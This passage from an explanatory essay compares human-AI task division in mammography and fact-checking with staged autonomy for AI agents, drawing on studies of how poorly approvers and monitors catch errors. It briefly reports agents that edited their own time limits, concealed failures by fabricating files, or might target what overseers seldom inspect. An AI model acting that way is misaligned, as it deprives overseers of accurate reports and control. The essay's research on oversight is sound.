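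An expert may also do worse on the cases that the AI handles poorly. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, reports a Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom in which a split of this kind cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection. Radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations that the AI was uncertain about. They can still help with those cases, but a clinic should not expect them to match their overall average.

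Frazer and colleagues simulated readers changing their minds, which shows how much readers' behaviour could matter but not how they will behave. Only a trial can measure that. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most studies still test algorithms in isolation.

### What the division costs

In *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decisionmaking in screening mammography* (2025), Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues compared three arrangements to find which would cost an American healthcare organisation least. These were radiologists alone, AI alone, and delegation, in which the AI clears low-risk women and radiologists read the rest. They did not include an arrangement in which radiologists see the AI's output.

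They tested 18 algorithms from a public contest, none of which had beaten radiologists. With the best one, delegation lowered the expected cost per mammogram by about 31% (from $498 to $344) when they assumed low software and lawsuit costs, and by about 17% (from $553 to $457) when they assumed high ones. In their model, as an algorithm improves, the cheapest choice usually moves from radiologists alone to delegation and then to AI alone.

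The dollar figures depend on doubtful inputs. The researchers priced each missed cancer at $756,000 or $1.16 million, based on compensation paid in malpractice cases, although many missed cancers presumably never lead to a payment. They also used a cancer rate of 0.127%, about a quarter of the rate typical of European screening. The calculation includes the organisation's costs but not the harm a late diagnosis does to the woman.

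### Choosing for each case

A more flexible rule can also specify when to show the expert the AI's assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for finding such a rule and tests it on fact-checking. The participants were ordinary American adults, who could look things up online. In the first experiment, 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements were true, after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

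The method needs only one curve from this experiment, which shows how often people are right at each probability the AI displays. The researchers compare that curve with the accuracy the AI would achieve alone. If the AI's probabilities are reliable, accepting a statement it rates 90% likely to be true will be right 90% of the time, and so will rejecting a statement it rates 10% likely to be true.

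When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. They gave it too little weight and spent less time on statements where it was confident. When its probability was 50%, following it would have been no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. The best rule therefore lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the rest.

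| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's probability for every case | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people alone decide the rest | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people who see its probability decide the rest | 75.1% |

A second experiment with new participants tested the method's predictions for five arrangements, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its opinion on the rest made no detectable difference, because an uncertain opinion gives them little information.

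These people were not experts, and their judgments had little in common with the AI's, so double-counting would have harmed them less than it might harm radiologists who examine the same image as the AI. The best division of work also changes as AI improves. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best rule would still give people a substantial share of the statements but would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

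In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) applied a rule of this kind to data from the chest X-ray experiment. For each X-ray and type of abnormality, a trained model chose among the AI alone, an unaided radiologist and a radiologist who had seen the AI's output. The score was 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1.

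The rule scored 0.795 for airspace opacity and 0.768 for the other category of abnormality, which concerns the heart and the centre of the chest. Giving every case to assisted radiologists, the best single arrangement in the training data, scored 0.771 and 0.743, so the rule's average gain was about 0.025.

About half of that gain required no case-by-case choice. The AI alone also scored 0.768 in the second category, so a clinic would have gained about 0.012 by giving that category to the AI and the first to assisted radiologists. The test used only 65 X-rays, so the rest of the gain could depend on a few of them. The researchers also tried adding a penalty for radiologists' time, in the same units as the score. The rule's average gain was 0.028 with a penalty of 0.02 per case and 0.010 with a penalty of 0.05. At 0.10, the rule gave every case to the AI and the gain disappeared.

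### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, and Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should mostly stop reading images together. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar describes radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the experiment's original conclusion that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI could be corrected, the best policy would rarely give a case to a radiologist assisted by AI.

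He and Topol propose three ways to separate the roles. The AI can go first, for example by summarising a patient's records before the radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the clinic can assign some cases to the AI, some to radiologists and some to both. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes their argument that merging the AI's work with the radiologist's can lead both to automation bias and to "automation neglect", in which people discount good advice.

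Separation prevents both errors. But in MASAI and PRAIM, readers who saw AI output got good results, so joint reading can work when the reader examines the images before the AI's marks appear. The case for separation is stronger where people add little to the AI's confident answers, as in the chest X-ray and fact-checking experiments.

One objection to letting the AI clear women on its own is that if it clears a woman who has cancer, no radiologist has made a mistake. Ahsen and colleagues note that American law does not make clear who would be liable, and that courts might apply the stricter standard for faulty products. In their model, higher liability for machines can make using radiologists alone the cheapest choice. Frazer and colleagues think the most promising pathways still have a person decide every case, even though letting the AI decide cases with extreme scores saved far more reading.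 Rajpurkar suggests that independent bodies could certify AI systems for clinical use, which would help establish what the systems can safely do but not who pays for an error.

Another worry is that an AI may have seen few examples of an unusual cancer and confidently give it a low score. Leibig and colleagues set their lower threshold so that the AI would wrongly clear about 3% of cancers in their development data. A single radiologist missed about 12%, so this may be acceptable on average, but it would be less acceptable if the AI repeatedly missed the same unusual type. The researchers found no significant fall in sensitivity for any subgroup they examined, but a very rare type would have too few cases to test.

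Experts might also lose skill. Under the Australian pathway that cut human readings by 81%, a radiologist who now reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read fewer than 1,000 unless she covered many more women. Few of those would be plainly normal, and readers may need to see normal mammograms to learn what normal variation looks like. The colonoscopy study makes such a loss plausible but does not show that it would happen here, and concentrating on difficult cases might instead improve her skill at those. A clinic could mix in some ordinary cases to keep her in practice, but reading them would take up some of the time saved.

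### When the machine is wrongly sure

Every arrangement that assigns cases to the AI depends on its confidence being reliable in the clinic that uses it. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the AI is calibrated, meaning that among statements it rates 75% likely to be true, 75% are true. They could calibrate GPT-4o's scores because they already had the correct answers. If the statements later changed so that only 60% of those rated 75% were true, the rule would still assign them to the AI, although people might get about 64% of them right.

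Mammography scores can shift in the same way when a clinic has different equipment or patients. Leibig and colleagues chose a threshold at which the AI alone matched radiologists' sensitivity on their development data, but at the two new sites the AI's sensitivity was 2.6 points lower than the radiologists'. Kelly and colleagues also had to reset their AI's threshold at one of the London services. In Leibig's study, the split arrangement kept its advantage at both new sites, but both belonged to the same national programme, and the tests covered equipment from only three manufacturers.

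A clinic can easily notice a rise in recalls within weeks, but not a rise in wrongly cleared cancers. If the AI clears 6,300 of every 10,000 women and one or two of those 6,300 have cancer, a radiologist who checks a random 5% of the cleared mammograms will come across about one such cancer for every 130,000 women screened. Interval cancers provide more evidence, but they take up to two or three years to appear, and by then the clinic may have new X-ray machines or a new version of the software.

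## What does this imply for giving AI agents autonomy in stages?

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Organisations often give agents autonomy gradually. At first, an agent only suggests actions. Next, it acts, but a person approves each action beforehand. Then it acts while someone monitors it, and finally it acts alone.

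Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a similar ladder with five levels, named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for advice |
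| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

Suggesting corresponds roughly to level 1 and acting with approval to level 4. Acting with monitoring and acting alone are both level 5, and differ in whether anyone reads the logs. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step.

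A middle stage of autonomy might be less safe than a later one, or even less safe than doing the work without an agent. People usually assume that each stage is safer than the next, because a person who can refuse an action can stop a mistake. That holds if she catches some errors, introduces none, and works as carefully as she would without the agent. Research on assisted experts casts doubt on the last two conditions. Mammogram readers overlooked cancers that the software had not marked, and in other work people with AI often did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

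The same assumption affects Feng and colleagues' proposed method for finding an agent's level. An evaluator sets a pass mark and, to save money, starts at the level where she expects the agent to pass. She then tests it again, with less user involvement if it passed and more if it failed. Suppose an agent would pass when users advise it (level 3), fail when they only approve its actions (level 4), and pass alone (level 5). An evaluator who starts at level 3 would see a pass and then a failure, and would never try level 5. Feng and colleagues do acknowledge that users can make results worse, for instance when the information is too complex for them to follow.

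### The precedent of driver assistance

Google's self-driving project ran into this problem in 2012, when it lent employees cars that could steer and brake by themselves on motorways. The volunteers had promised to watch the road at all times and knew cameras were recording them. One turned round at motorway speed to search the back seat for his laptop. John Krafcik, who ran the project's successor, Waymo, told Reuters in 2017 that others had napped, put on make-up or used their phones. Google gave up on driver assistance and worked only on cars that need no driver.

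The recordings were evidence of inattention, but they could not show whether assisted drivers would crash more often than unassisted ones, because the car's good driving might have made up for their lapses.

Crash records suggest that partial automation in cars has little effect on crash rates, for better or worse. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported on Nissan and BMW cars that stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. It found no convincing evidence that these systems prevented more crashes than separate features, such as automatic emergency braking, already did.

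Driverless cars seem to do better than cars that assist a driver. Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison and involves few serious crashes. The two kinds of car also use different automation. A lane-keeping system would soon crash without a driver. A driver using one does far better than the system would alone, and about as well as she would unassisted, which supports neither the weak claim nor the strong one. Google's experience is better evidence for the narrower claim that people stop supervising a machine soon after they see it working well, even if they have promised to keep watching.

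### How many mistakes do overseers catch?

Scalable oversight is the research problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this problem, using hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers. For each question, they guessed, then questioned a language model as much as they liked, then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four. People alone scored 55%, people with the model 71%, and the model alone 75%. People with the model did slightly worse than the model alone, which supports the weak claim, but much better than people alone, which contradicts the strong claim.

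Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, though their overall accuracy was not reliably higher.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, while the AI alone was again right 75% of the time. Checking made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming each one may make the conclusion seem more reliable.

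Another ten people did the research without any AI and scored 73% on average, but their scores varied much more. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of the 106. The AI may have lowered good researchers' scores as well as raising weak ones', though ten people are too few to tell.

Both experiments used non-expert participants and language models that are now old. In an earlier, more encouraging study, people using a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found signs that people had answered the factual questions they knew and left the rest to the model. That strategy works less well as models become able to answer nearly every question the person can.

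In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 programmers overseeing a coding agent on six short tasks each. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks did not detect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 defects the checks missed. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

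The programmers did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases. Their checks produced evidence of the defect in only 35, and in five of those the programmer did not realise what the evidence meant. One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. The study had no group that wrote the code without an agent, so it cannot show whether the programmers would have made fewer mistakes alone.

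Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the approval stage in Claude Code, the company's own programming agent. In one session, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the agent's commands, and the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. A separate AI classifier that can automatically block commands stopped 89% of the same commands.

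The testers caught only 6 dangerous commands that the check had let through, while the check caught 800 that the testers had approved. If a refusal from either had been enough, together they would have caught 943 out of 1,053, or 89.6%. The testers therefore added almost nothing to the check on this kind of error.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since removing approval requests makes its product more convenient. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The comparison does not count false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored perfectly. No testers saw the automatic verdict before deciding, so the comparison cannot test either claim about assistance. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands that were supposed to be obvious.

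### Approval in daily use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run something. Most of these requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. In the experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, and this drop is a better sign of carelessness.

Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts. The difference from requests to run commands could be partly because a plan concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does, while a command has technical effects she may understand less well. People may also find plans more interesting to read.

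Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. The share of turns in which the user interrupts the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the numbers. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Also, a user who has turned off approvals can no longer object by refusing a request, so she has to interrupt instead. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

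Whatever the reason, many users move the agent to a later stage of autonomy themselves. An organisation may believe it is at the approval stage when much of its staff only monitors the agent or no longer oversees it.

Approvals can also mislead whoever decides when an agent is ready for the next stage. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous, and its approvers catch 13.6% of those, or about 7. A manager who assumes every approved action was safe will think the agent is about seven times safer than it is.

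Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of an agent makes people worse at overseeing it, because it weakens the concentration and knowledge of the work that oversight requires. They add that developers train and evaluate agents partly on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that are better at getting approval and harder to check.

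They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, so the user must follow its plan while it is under way. This difference is real, but it does not prove that people cannot learn. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other settings, such as colonoscopy, and is uncertain even there. Nobody has yet shown that a year of supervising agents makes someone worse at supervising them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) acknowledge the wider problem that most work on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

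*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, focuses less on the user's mind than on what she has to work with. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents, and concluded that an overseer must know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and have the chance to step in before the damage is done. A pause button meets only part of this need, because she also has to know when to press it. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, since rare failures are easier to miss.

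Passi worked on all three of these papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. But the basic point fits the experiments. The programmers who missed silent defects had full control of the code but no reason to look where the defects were.

### How far does the comparison with mammography go?

Reading a mammogram takes one judgement, and it usually becomes clear within a year or two whether the woman had cancer. An agent's task may involve hundreds of steps, each depending on earlier ones. If a task has 200 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, about 18% of tasks will include a harmful step. An approver who catches 13.6% of harmful steps reduces that to about 16%, and a check that catches 89% reduces it to about 2%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which they often won't be, but they show why a small chance of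 error at each step matters much more for agents.

Length also has an advantage, because a person can stop an agent halfway and undo what it has done, whereas a reader who clears a woman with cancer may not get another chance to catch it for years. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its general programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is approximate because an AI model classified the actions without seeing the customers' whole systems. If it is roughly right, an organisation could require approval for fewer than one action in a hundred and still cover the irreversible ones.

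The cost of errors also varies more. Imagine that in 1,000 tasks an agent alone makes 10 mistakes, nine costing $100 each and one costing $1 million. With a person involved, there are 20 mistakes, each costing $100. The pair makes twice as many errors but does about $999,000 less damage. Sensitivity and specificity would make the person's involvement look harmful here because they ignore the cost of each error. They could also overstate her value if she catches the trivial mistakes but approves the expensive one.

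For some work, nobody ever learns the right answer. If a company follows an agent's market analysis, no later test, such as a biopsy in medicine, can show whether another analysis would have been better. In science, an agent can reach a correct result by an unacceptable method. Passi and Singh cite Sakana AI's AI Scientist. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to change the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only the final results could have missed this.

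With agents, the reviewer's information may also overlap differently with the machine's. A radiologist looks at the image itself, but someone approving an agent's action often relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing. If that account is wrong, she and the agent will both be wrong. But she knows what she asked for and why, and the agent may not. Under the double-counting model, her approval should add little information about technical details and much more about whether the agent has understood the job.

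Unlike software that reads mammograms, an agent with aims of its own might choose its errors according to what the reviewer is likely to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, and they worry that agents could learn what overseers seldom inspect. This possibility makes human approval less reliable, but it is also a reason not to give up oversight merely because the agent does better on average. Good average performance on ordinary tasks is little evidence that an agent will still behave well when it has something to gain by misbehaving.

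### Why keep an approval stage anyway?

An approval stage can limit damage even if the approver is inattentive, because organisations typically also restrict the agent at that stage, giving it access to fewer files, smaller sums of money or a copy of the real system. These restrictions are a separate safeguard that does not depend on the approver, so an organisation could keep them while dropping the approvals.

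The stage also produces data. The approvals are poor data, as the example of 50 dangerous actions shows, but the record of what the agent tried to do is valuable if someone independent examines a random sample of it. An agent that worked alone from the first day would leave the same record, but its mistakes would already have taken effect.

Having a named person approve a payment also makes someone responsible for it. That person can be asked why they approved it, and has a reason to object to a bad payment. Passi and Singh warn that this easily becomes a way to blame someone who had no real chance of preventing the failure. They recommend giving overseers time, training and authority, and making developers and employers share the responsibility.

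Human approval without careful review can be worse than no approval if people rely on it. In Anthropic's test, human approval caught 13.6%, which is still better than having no check and catching nothing. But if the company had skipped the automatic check because a person was already approving everything, it would have lost most of its protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

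### A test for each stage

Organisations can test the weak and strong claims for agents with the same three arms used for mammograms. All three arms should get the same cases, including some with known errors.

Researchers comparing finished work have to plant the errors in the material that all three arms receive, such as a duplicate invoice in a set of accounts. If they alter the agent's output instead, the machine arm fails by design and the expert working alone never sees the error. When the job is to judge an agent's actions, the dangerous action can itself be the case under review, and the machine being tested is then an automatic check.

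| Stage | Expert alone | Assisted expert | Machine alone | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Does the task | Does the task with the agent's suggestions | Agent does the task in a closed copy of the system | A trap in the source material |
| Acting with approval | Judges each action unaided | Judges each action after seeing the check's verdict | Check allows or blocks each action | A harmful action among harmless ones |
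| Acting under monitoring | Watches recorded runs unaided | Watches the same runs with automatic alerts | Monitor stops runs by itself | A harmful turn partway through a long run |
| Acting alone | Does the task | Reviews the agent's finished work | Agent does the task, with its automatic checks | A trap in the source material |

If the assisted expert does worse than both the unassisted expert and the AI alone, the organisation should redesign the assisted stage or skip it. If the assisted expert's performance falls between the two, the choice depends on whether the organisation is willing to let the AI work alone. The test that compares them should also count false alarms and weight errors by how serious they are, because otherwise an approver who refuses everything would score well.

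### How many cases would it take?

Suppose experts alone catch 87% of errors, and the organisation wants to know if assistance lowers this to 83%. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. Those choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the errors needed in each arm:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.87 × 0.13 + 0.83 × 0.17) / (0.87 − 0.83)² ≈ 1,250

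If 5 cases in 1,000 contain an error, each arm of the trial needs about 250,000 cases. At ten minutes a case, the two arms with human reviewers would together take about 83,000 hours. Few organisations would run a trial that large before letting an agent handle their invoices.

Planting errors reduces the number of cases. With an error in one case out of ten, 1,250 errors require 12,500 cases per arm.

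A paired design, in which people judge each case both with and without assistance, reduces it further. Only errors caught in one condition and missed in the other affect the comparison. Suppose people catch 7% of errors only without assistance and 3% only with it, which gives the same four-point fall. The test then needs about 490 errors, which means judging 4,900 cases twice and takes about 1,600 hours. If more errors are caught in only one condition, say 12% without assistance and 8% with it, the test needs about 980 errors.

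These figures treat every judgement as independent. If there are only a few reviewers, each one's habits will affect many judgements, so a reliable test needs more reviewers and probably more cases.

Planting errors has other drawbacks. People who see an error in one case out of ten will be more alert than people who see one in two hundred. The result can also depend on which errors are planted. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another, a difference the researchers had not foreseen. Errors taken from real incidents would be more convincing than invented ones, but they would still leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet. Someone must also make sure that planted errors never reach a customer.

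If the same person reviews a case under both conditions, researchers should separate the sessions by several weeks and randomise which condition comes first. They can instead give the case to two different people, but differences between reviewers will then affect the comparison again.

A much smaller test can still find a large failure. With 100 planted errors, an organisation can measure a catch rate near 87% to within about seven percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish 87% from 83%, but more than precise enough to reveal that approvers are catching only 14%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in everyday work for this purpose, and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They recognise that this is a form of surveillance, which employers could misuse.

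Such checks may also improve the oversight they measure. After the programmers in Dissanayake's study saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase, but several programmers said they had become more suspicious.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

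Awareness is a modest requirement. Google's volunteers knew they had to watch the road, and the programmers knew the automatic checks were incomplete. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, similarly argues that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that she can still tell when she should. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

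It also does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The standalone group includes AI for employment, education and credit decisions, so an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that writes ordinary software would not. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year when the whole act is expected to be in effect.

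One reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready before the obligations begin. Those standards could have providers measure how many planted errors overseers catch with and without the system. The duty is to make people aware of automation bias, and these measurements would provide evidence about whether they resist it.
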